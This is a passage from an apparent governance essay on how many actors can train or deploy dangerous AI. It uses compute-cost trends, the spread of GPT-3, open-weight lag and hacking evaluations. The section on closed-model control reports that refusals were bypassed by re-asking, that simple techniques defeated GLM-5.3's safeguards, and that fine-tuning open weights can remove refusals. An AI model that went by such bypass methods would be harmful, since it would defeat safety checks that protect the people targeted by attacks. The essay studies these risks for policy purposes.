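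In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within three points of the leader, which seemed to contradict the April analysis. Ten weeks earlier, in May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted his estimate with Kimi K3's results as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. The results don't contradict his estimate, because a model can match the leaders on general benchmarks and trail them in hacking. In October, Moonshot's next model was 12 points behind the leader on the new version of Artificial Analysis' index. The April analysis has held up so far, since Chinese companies have come close but none has come first in any of these rankings.

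### Models missing from the public rankings

Testers can rank only the models they can run. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first on the index, but Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that it was "currently unavailable", so the best model people could use scored four points lower. Google at first gave Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon only to selected users. A model that its developer uses only internally doesn't appear at all, even if it is already speeding up the developer's research.

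Comparing companies by release date can hide a lead or exaggerate one. If two companies are level in public, but one releases its models four months after finishing them and the other after one month, the first is about three months ahead. If the company that appears to be behind waits longer to release, the public gap overstates how far behind it is. The choice of date also affects how many companies fall within the twelve-month window for 2025. The three Chinese companies were 8½ months behind, measured from the release of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI also lists an earlier publication date for o3, in December 2024, and counting from then would put all three just outside the window.

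Keeping the best models private would also make distillation harder, so the followers could fall further behind without the public rankings showing it until the next release.

An entirely unknown competitor is less likely than a known one with a hidden lead, at least at the scale of the largest companies. The 2020 survey found six projects that were active in 2017 but had no public presence then, but none was large. Levin and Maas argued in 2020 that a secret American or Chinese effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have started persistent rumours, because AI research was so open. That argument has weakened as the leading companies publish less about their methods.

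## Could only a few actors train dangerous systems?

A developer that falls two years behind the leaders is no longer at the frontier, but it can still train any system it could train before. It can usually train more capable ones too, because the same money buys a better model each year. The number of actors able to train a system above a fixed danger threshold can therefore keep growing while the number at the frontier stays at three.

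### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues derive this growth from their formula for compute efficiency, *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), in which *f*ₕ turns an investment of *i* dollars into operations and *f*ₐ turns those operations into performance. Both functions rise over time.

If *i* stays fixed, *p* rises, so the same budget buys a better model each year. This is the *performance effect*. If *p* stays fixed, the investment needed to reach it falls, so more actors can afford it. This is the *access effect*. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year.

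Suppose efficiency improves by a factor of *E* each year. After *t* years, a capability that costs *K* dollars today will cost *K*/*E*ᵗ, and a budget of *B* dollars will buy what *B* × *E*ᵗ dollars buys today. Every actor's buying power grows by the same factor, so the richest actor keeps its relative lead, but more and more actors can afford the capability.

Suppose a dangerous capability initially costs $1 billion to train, and training efficiency improves fourfold a year. Suppose also that three actors can spend $1 billion on a training run, 10 can spend at least $250 million, 31 at least $63 million and 100 at least $16 million, and that budgets stay fixed.

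| Year | Cost of the capability | Actors who can afford it | What $1 billion buys, at year 0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 3 | $1 billion of training |
| 1 | $250 million | 10 | $4 billion |
| 2 | $63 million | 31 | $16 billion |
| 3 | $16 million | 100 | $64 billion |

After three years, a hundred actors can train the dangerous system, but the same three are still at the frontier because nobody else has matched their budgets.

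In practice, budgets change. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of frontier training grows 3.5 times a year. At that rate, each of the three leaders would be spending $43 billion by year 3, about 2,700 times the cost of the old dangerous system. That system would be easier to build than ever, even though the frontier would be harder to join. If all the other actors doubled their budgets every year, nearly 600 of them could afford the dangerous system by year 3, assuming the same spread of budgets continues down to about $2 million.

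The example also assumes that everyone has the same algorithms, which was closer to the truth in 2019 than it is now. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data that year, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy matters, though apparently less than money. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 14 to 18% of the differences in performance between language models to advantages specific to one company. Among the best-performing models, these advantages mattered much less than the roughly 5,000-fold growth in training compute.

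### How GPT-3 spread

The best-documented historical case is GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in May 2020. Ben Cottier's 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, trace how other developers came to have similar models.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3. It delayed publishing its results by about nine months, so anyone counting in early 2021 how many developers could train such a model would have missed DeepMind. Nobody deliberately replicated GPT-3 and released an equally good model until Meta did so with OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3.

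The main obstacle for most developers was the cost of compute, followed by a shortage of engineers who had trained large models. Data was comparatively cheap, and most of the necessary ideas were public. DeepMind and Google already had the compute and the engineers. They seem to have lacked the knowledge that such a large language model would be so useful, which OpenAI supplied by publishing. Cottier estimated that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have taken about six months to make the discovery, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

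Meta's copy was much cheaper than the original. These are Cottier's central estimates:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost of the final run fell about sevenfold in two years, or 2.7-fold a year. Much of the drop probably came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used.

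Money could also make up for some missing expertise. Cottier thought that replicating GPT-3 on a total compute budget of $2 million would require staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, he thought there would be room for more mistakes, and about four people with two years' relevant experience between them would be enough. Even so, he was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3, no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had publicly produced a comparable model on its own. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried but not yet succeeded.

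For GPT-3's level of capability, the training claim held for about two years but not much longer, even though GPT-3 was no longer the best model after seven months. Cottier counted a model as similar to GPT-3 only if its developer had used at least 10²³ FLOP to train it. The number of notable models above that threshold rose from two in 2020 to 54 in 2023, according to figures in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). By May 2025 there were at least 324 such models, notable or not, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Training with 10²³ FLOP can now cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026).

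### How fast the cost is falling

How long the training claim stays true for a new capability depends mostly on how fast the cost of training a system with that capability falls. Hardware's contribution to that fall is better understood than software's. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Estimates of software's contribution differ enormously.

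*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that agree that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three to four each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guessed a factor of about ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked only at models released between 2023 and 2025, and tracked the least compute any developer had needed to reach each level of capability. It found a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how it averaged the levels, and predicted about 20 for the following year.

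*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) implies a much lower figure. The researchers trained small language models with and without inventions of the past decade to measure how much compute each saved. Most saved less than half, and the ones tested together gave less than a tenfold improvement. An earlier study had put total progress between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could explain most of that only by assuming that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the amount of compute. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, including a 352-fold gain from switching to the Transformer.

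This matters for the access effect because a developer can make that switch only once. Whoever first trains a dangerous system will presumably use a Transformer or something better, so later developers won't cut their compute 352-fold by adopting one. Dividing 3,360 by 352 leaves an improvement of about 9.5-fold between 2017 and 2023, or a factor of roughly 1.5 a year. That is probably too low, because the calculation mostly leaves out better training data and improvements made after a model's main training run. The extrapolation is also very long, since the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the compute at the scale being estimated.

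The table shows what these rates would do to a $1 billion capability in three years if hardware also improved by 49% a year.

| Yearly improvement from software | Cost after three years |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $90 million |
| 3 times | $11 million |
| 10 times | $300,000 |
| 20 times | $38,000 |

If budgets are spread as assumed earlier, about 23 actors could train a dangerous system in the top row, instead of a hundred. In the bottom row, those actors would include a great many private individuals.

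The last two rows are hard to believe as forecasts. Ho remarked that a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek's V3 model about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs aren't all that different. He suspected that much of the gain came from better data, including data that stronger models had generated. DistilBERT, for instance, learned from a larger language model, BERT, and kept 97% of its capabilities with 3% of the compute. Developers can save compute this way only after someone has built the stronger model and let others use it.

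Small developers may also gain less than large ones from the same invention. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. In that case, a developer with a small budget would gain from cheaper chips but not from better algorithms, even if the leaders published them.

### Counts and forecasts of large training runs

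Another way to test the training claim is to count the models above a fixed amount of training compute. Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the range was 45 to 148, with a median of 81. They projected how much compute the world would use for training, then divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023.

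They also forecast that a nearly constant 14 to 16 models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. The first forecast is a running total and the second counts only new models, so the third column below makes them comparable by subtracting each year's median total from the next year's.

| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP at year's end | New that year | New within tenfold of the largest run |
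|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 15 |

Even after the correction, the number of new models above the fixed line still more than doubles in three years, while the number near the top hardly changes.

The steady last column is only weak evidence for the frontier claim. Kumar and Manning assumed that developers would keep dividing compute between the largest runs and the rest much as before, which made a roughly constant number of models near the top almost inevitable. The actual numbers for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11. Epoch AI had to assume a number of models near the largest run in 2030 for its projections, and its scenarios ranged from three to 56.

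The two forecasts agree fairly well at first about how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, then separate:

| Start of year | Kumar and Manning's median | Epoch AI's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7 | 10 |
| 2027 | 24 | about 30 |
| 2028 | 47 | 80 |

Epoch AI expected 235 such models by the start of 2030, or from 61 to 528 depending on how fast investment and the number of new models grew.

Actual counts are harder to find, partly because companies now publish little about their training runs. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. The 33 identified models roughly match Kumar and Manning's forecast, which rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025.

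These are counts of models, but the training claim is about actors. Only 12 developers trained the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of them. If developers kept averaging 2.75 models each, 165 models would mean 60 developers. The true number could well be lower, since the established companies keep training more models. Neither forecast covers the number of developers, which Epoch AI listed as a task for future work.

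The count of 12 also includes only developers that trained such a model, and more could have. Anthropic said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That suggests 10²⁵ FLOP cost very roughly $10 million. Many companies and nearly every government could find that much, so the others probably lacked skilled people, chips or interest rather than money.

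Some very capable developers are missing from the 12 as well. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were all within nine months of the leader at the end of 2025, but none of the 33 models is theirs. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. R1 nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on some tests, although Epoch AI guessed that o1 had taken ten times as much compute to train. A regulator who watched only training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore have missed DeepSeek while watching the Saudi oil company Aramco, which is on the list but was nowhere near the frontier.

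### Whether small budgets catch up

Earlier in 2025, three of the researchers who studied the origins of algorithmic progress had argued that the advantage of large budgets will not last. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, started from a standard scaling law that relates a language model's *loss*, or how badly it predicts text, to its training compute *C*:

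*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, and each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the remaining loss above that floor. The paper compares a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies spending by about 3.6 each year. For both, hardware improves 1.4 times a year and algorithms 2.8 times, or 3.9 times together.

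With these numbers, the leader's advantage in loss grows to 0.20 in a little over three years and then shrinks. It is 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is spending about $340 million, and 0.03 after fifteen. The small developer narrows the gap because the leader's loss is already near the floor. Under an older scaling law with weaker returns to compute, the advantage peaks after about ten years.

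In the same model, the small, "meek" developer falls further behind the leader in time even as it catches up in loss. The leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year and the small developer's 3.9-fold, so the small developer needs 1.93 years to match one year of the leader's growth. It reaches the leader's third-year level nearly three years late and the leader's tenth-year level more than nine years late.

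So for the training claim, it matters how early the leader passes the danger threshold. If the leader trains the first dangerous system in year 3, a developer with a $1,000 budget can train one before year 6. If the leader gets there in year 10, the small developer needs until year 19. Actors with budgets in between would get there sooner than the small developer.

The model also assumes that small developers benefit fully from new algorithms, but the later paper by Gundlach and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year for the small developer and 2.8 for the leader, the gap in loss after ten years is 0.25 instead of 0.09.

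A small difference in loss may still be a large difference in what a model can do. Gundlach and colleagues found that large developers keep their advantage for longer on tasks where several steps must all go right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it 12% of the time. In a contest such as hacking, even a slightly better model might win most of the time. Gundlach and colleagues' data on open models was inconclusive, and the gap between small and large models appeared steady or growing. They acknowledged that their argument concerns models that imitate human text, and they were uncertain about models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data.

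Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to keep their advantage unless performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for recognising handwritten digits. Large investors would therefore keep encountering new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, so overseeing these investors would address the most severe risks "at least for a time". By contrast, *Meek Models* concludes that restricting compute may not be enough and that governments might have to regulate data, algorithms or research as well.

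In both papers, the cost of any fixed capability falls until a great many actors can afford it. The papers differ mainly on whether the leaders will have something much better by then. The size of their lead affects how well they could protect everyone else. A company with a superior model might find security holes before people with weaker models could exploit them. But Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

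The first developer to train a dangerous system may also not be the first to notice the danger, because users of a poorly tested model may discover what it can do before the developer does. Part of the period when only a few actors can train such a system may therefore pass before anyone knows it has begun.

### The unknown position of the danger threshold

The weakness of all these counts is that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a dangerous system. Each row of the table uses a different threshold, with Epoch AI's figure for the lowest and its list of large models for the rest.

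| If the danger threshold was at | Known models above it by mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | At least 324 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33, and possibly up to 55 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | None |

The claim that few actors could train a dangerous system in 2025 is reasonable if the threshold for danger is 10²⁶ FLOP, but not if it is 10²³. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP and the Biden administration's rules on AI exports used 10²⁶, but these legal thresholds don't settle which figure is right. Kumar and Manning describe such thresholds as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.

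A fixed number of FLOP can also produce more dangerous systems as algorithms improve. If a capability took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and software improved threefold a year, it would take about 4 × 10²⁴ by 2028, which is below both legal thresholds. Counts above a fixed threshold reflect cheaper chips and larger budgets but not better algorithms, so they understate how quickly the number of actors able to train dangerous systems grows. Ranking models by compute can also mislead. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, according to a piece listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because it concentrated on improving a smaller model after its main training run.

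Finally, some dangerous systems might need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues expected most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they noted an exception for specialised biological tools, such as models that predict how a virus's proteins interact with its host. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its protein-structure predictor, with about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 around the same time. At the hardware prices assumed in *Meek Models*, 10²⁰ FLOP costs about $1,000. If a tool of that size could help someone make a biological weapon, the number of actors able to train it would depend on who had the right data and expertise, and counting large training runs would not reveal that number.

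## Could only a few actors deploy dangerous systems?

Running a model costs far less than training it, so once a developer publishes its weights or loses control of them, many actors could deploy the model even if only a few could train one like it. Whether the deployment claim has already failed depends on what "deploy" means, because the word covers three abilities, and the number of actors who have each one varies widely.

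### Service, single copy, many copies

| Ability | What an actor needs | Who can take the ability away |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model through its developer's service | An account and money for the fees | The developer, at any time |
| Running one copy of the weights | The weights and a few servers | The owner of the servers, if the actor rents them |
| Running very many copies | The weights, perhaps millions of processors, and electricity for them | Chip suppliers, large cloud companies and governments |

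Millions of people use the best models through a service. The claim that only a few actors could deploy dangerous systems doesn't count these users as long as developers can refuse dangerous requests, but developers don't always succeed in refusing them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentioned a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks. A developer that discovers such a customer can close the account, but it can't cut off someone who has the weights.

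A rich customer may still get more work out of a service than someone else gets from a private copy. A criminal group with the weights and three servers can run only as many AI agents as those servers support, while a bank might have thousands running on a developer's machines, though subject to the developer's terms.

### The hardware for one copy

Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers in its weights. To save memory, people who run large models often compress each parameter to about half a byte:

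2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding 1,400 gigabytes of weights takes 18 of them, before any working memory for the text the model reads and writes. In practice the compression is slightly less efficient. Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter, which brings Kimi K3 to 1.5 terabytes and 19 processors. H100s usually come eight to a server, so a realistic installation would be three servers with 24 processors, leaving about 400 gigabytes for working memory.

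At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues gave, 24 H100s cost about $750,000. Renting them at, say, $3 an hour each would cost $72 an hour. Many thousands of companies could afford that, and so could a successful criminal gang. Smaller models need far fewer processors. GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so three 80-gigabyte processors can hold it.

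The MIRI proposal would let people keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them, a limit Scher and colleagues chose to prevent secret training. Sixteen H100s could not quite hold one copy of Kimi K3 at this level of compression, but they could run GLM-5.3 Flash.

### Why misuse and dominance differ

Many kinds of misuse need only one copy of a model. A group that wants to break into a company's network needs a certain amount of skilled work, regardless of how many copies others have. When the model finishes, the same copy can start on another target. It can also work on several targets at once, because separate tasks share the weights and each adds only its own working memory.

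Economic or military dominance requires doing more work than one's rivals. Suppose one installation of 24 processors does the work of 100 people. Matching a workforce of 10 million would take 100,000 installations, or 2.4 million processors, and cost about $75 billion. A rival with twice as many processors could still do twice as much work.

Very few actors have hardware on that scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving 18% for all other countries. These figures don't measure who uses the chips, since a foreign company can rent an American data centre. But the American government could stop these rentals, and a country that depends on rented chips is badly placed to challenge it.

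The hardware is also getting better at running models. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. An actor whose share of that capacity stayed at 1% could run 4.6 times as many agents as a year before. So the number of actors able to run one dangerous copy can rise quickly while the number able to outproduce everyone else stays the same, much as the training claim can fail while the frontier claim holds.

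### GPT-2 and LLaMA

Developers have tried to control who can run their models since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and could write passable news stories. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only a version with 124 million parameters. It then released larger versions in May and August, watching for misuse between releases.

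In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they had trained from OpenAI's description of GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. All of these models could run on an ordinary gaming card, since the weights of the largest took up about 3 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

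Meta's attempt failed differently, through a leak. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded and shared them. Within days the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. In Meta's own tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, so people could now run a model on a home computer with capabilities that had required a data centre in 2020.

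OpenAI lost control of GPT-2 because outsiders could train a copy, so the claim that only a few actors could train such systems had already failed at that level of capability. Few outsiders could have trained the largest version of LLaMA in early 2023, but they didn't need to, because Meta had given the weights to more people than it could trust. Better security might have kept LLaMA's weights under Meta's control, but it wouldn't have stopped outsiders from training a copy of GPT-2.

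Neither model was above any plausible danger threshold, so the two cases are evidence of how control fails, but not of what happens afterwards. Meta soon stopped trying to restrict access to its models. In July 2023 it published the weights of Llama 2, which SemiAnalysis calls the first open model to approach the frontier.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Since then the deployment claim has depended largely on how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI has estimated this lag several times. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gave an estimate on 3 December using a different index. Two other estimates cover only hacking, one from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and one by Barry for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on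 cyber*.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
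| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, two open models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | General capability, models that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |

For its October 2025 figure, Epoch AI took each score on its Capabilities Index and measured the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. It counted an open model as having caught up if its score was within the margin of error of the closed model's. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The gap sometimes closed completely, as in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level for a while with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the index that Raschka used, the same Llama model was 71 days behind at release.

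In the later study, Epoch AI took each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, found the best open model, and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, but it rose to six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one to count as having caught up. This choice of rule made more difference than the apparent change from three months to four. The two studies also averaged over different things, so together they are only weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

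The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI warned that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers focus on the public benchmarks. Leading companies also don't always release their best models.

A daily average of the lag can also overstate how much warning the world gets before an open version arrives. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model of early December 2026, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December Raschka put it 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. In general, if open models arrive *L* days behind and a better one appears every *R* days, the average lag is *L* + *R*/2. With a lag of 64 days at release and a new leader every 120 days, the average would be 124 days, but people would have only 64 days to prepare for the open version.

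### The lag in hacking

The best evidence on dangerous capabilities is for hacking. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

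AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests. The networks also had no defenders, so a model that succeeds on them might fail against a well-protected company. However, AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the results may slightly understate their abilities.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long attempt on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help with an attack that V4-Pro sometimes completes, but not with one where it always gets stuck at the same step.

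These tests followed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, made in April 2026 by two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release, but still rated it significantly below the strongest closed American models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was therefore premature in arguing in June that open models were already close enough to settle the debate.

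Z.ai's next model fits Uren's argument better. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete, sophisticated attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had first done five months earlier. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If hacking ability becomes dangerous at about the level of Mythos Preview, the claim that only a few actors could deploy dangerous systems held for hacking for five months at most. If it becomes dangerous only above GLM-5.3's level, the claim may still be true.

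### Models that fit on a gaming card

An attacker who won't rent servers, perhaps because the owner might notice, has to use a model small enough for a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI looked at what would run on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost less than $2,500. The card has about 30 gigabytes of usable memory. Epoch AI set aside about 9 gigabytes for working memory and software, which left room for a compressed model with about 40 billion parameters.

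The best models of that size matched the frontier models of six to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis' index but 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Small models may be tuned to particular benchmarks, so their lag in practice could be longer. Epoch AI also assumed fairly short texts. Allowing for the long chains of reasoning that models often produce would leave room for a model with only about 25 billion parameters.

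Kimi K3 is 70 times as large as the biggest model that would fit on one gaming card. The card's owner can't run it at a useful speed and must wait for a small model that is equally good. The finding that this takes less than a year predates the large jumps of 2026 and does not cover hacking, so it is uncertain whether it still holds.

### What developers of closed models still control

The deployment claim is strongest for models that their developers have not released at all. If a company finishes a model four months before releasing it, and an open model matches it three months after the release, nobody outside the company has the weights of an equally good model for seven months.

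A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still improve its safeguards after release when someone bypasses them. With open weights, users can often train the model to stop refusing. Safeguards on open models barely hindered AISI's tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past these refusals by asking again.

In a direct comparison by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in this conclusion, though AISI's experience with other open models also supports it. Attackers can also try more sophisticated techniques.

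Keeping the weights also lets a developer give different users different abilities. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The public therefore got most of the uses of one of the world's best models, while Anthropic chose who would get the riskiest uses.

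Under this arrangement, Anthropic decides how many actors have the riskiest abilities, as long as nobody steals the weights. But because the two products share a model, a Fable customer who defeated the safeguards would have much of what Mythos customers have. The restriction also loses much of its value once an open model catches up. If open models stayed four to seven months behind in hacking, as they have been recently, one would catch up between March and June 2027.

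Z.ai tried a weaker form of control with GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Once it published the weights, it could not refuse anyone access to them.

### What a few months buy defenders

A lag of months gives defenders time to use a capability before attackers have it. This should work especially well in software security, because a defender and an attacker with the same model will tend to find many of the same flaws. If the defender finds and fixes them first, the attacker has fewer left to exploit.

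Firefox is the best example so far. Mozilla, which makes the browser, had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and Mozilla's improved methods for directing them and filtering the results. An organisation without engineers who can do that would gain less from the same head start.

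Anthropic gave other trusted defenders access too, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But someone then has to write a fix for each flaw, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

Suppose it takes a month to find and fix a flaw, and half the remaining users install the update in each month after that. With a head start of five months, about 6% of users are still exposed when attackers get the same capability. With a head start of two months, half of all users are still exposed, which is eight times as many.

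The users who are slowest to adopt defences may matter most. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argued that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since a defence that spreads automatically reaches a browser much sooner than a hospital's old equipment.

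Events in late 2026 don't yet show whether the head start was long enough. So many critical vulnerabilities were disclosed in October that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also mentioned a report that cyberattack responders were under strain, which he took as a sign that the system was working. We would expect a wave of disclosures if defenders were using new tools to find old flaws, but attackers with the same tools could also cause one. The number of successful attacks would be better evidence than the number of flaws.

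A few months would help much less against biological weapons. Human bodies can't be updated like software, and developing a vaccine, making enough of it and vaccinating people usually takes far longer than any of the lags measured so far. A head start might let a government begin that work, but to finish it, the government would need to keep the dangerous model's weights out of circulation for years.

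## Could the few be coordinated or controlled?

Three American companies held the top places in nearly every public ranking of 2026. That is about as small a group as anyone planning mutual restraint could hope for, so if small numbers were enough for an agreement, one should have been achievable. Whether it was depends on who has to agree: companies in one country, companies in different countries, or states.

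### The temptation to cheat

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues (technical report, 2013; *AI & Society*, 2016) helps explain why a small group may still fail to agree. In the model, a team that lowers its safety, *s*, is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals.

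Suppose *n* teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. Their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *µ*. One team then considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*.
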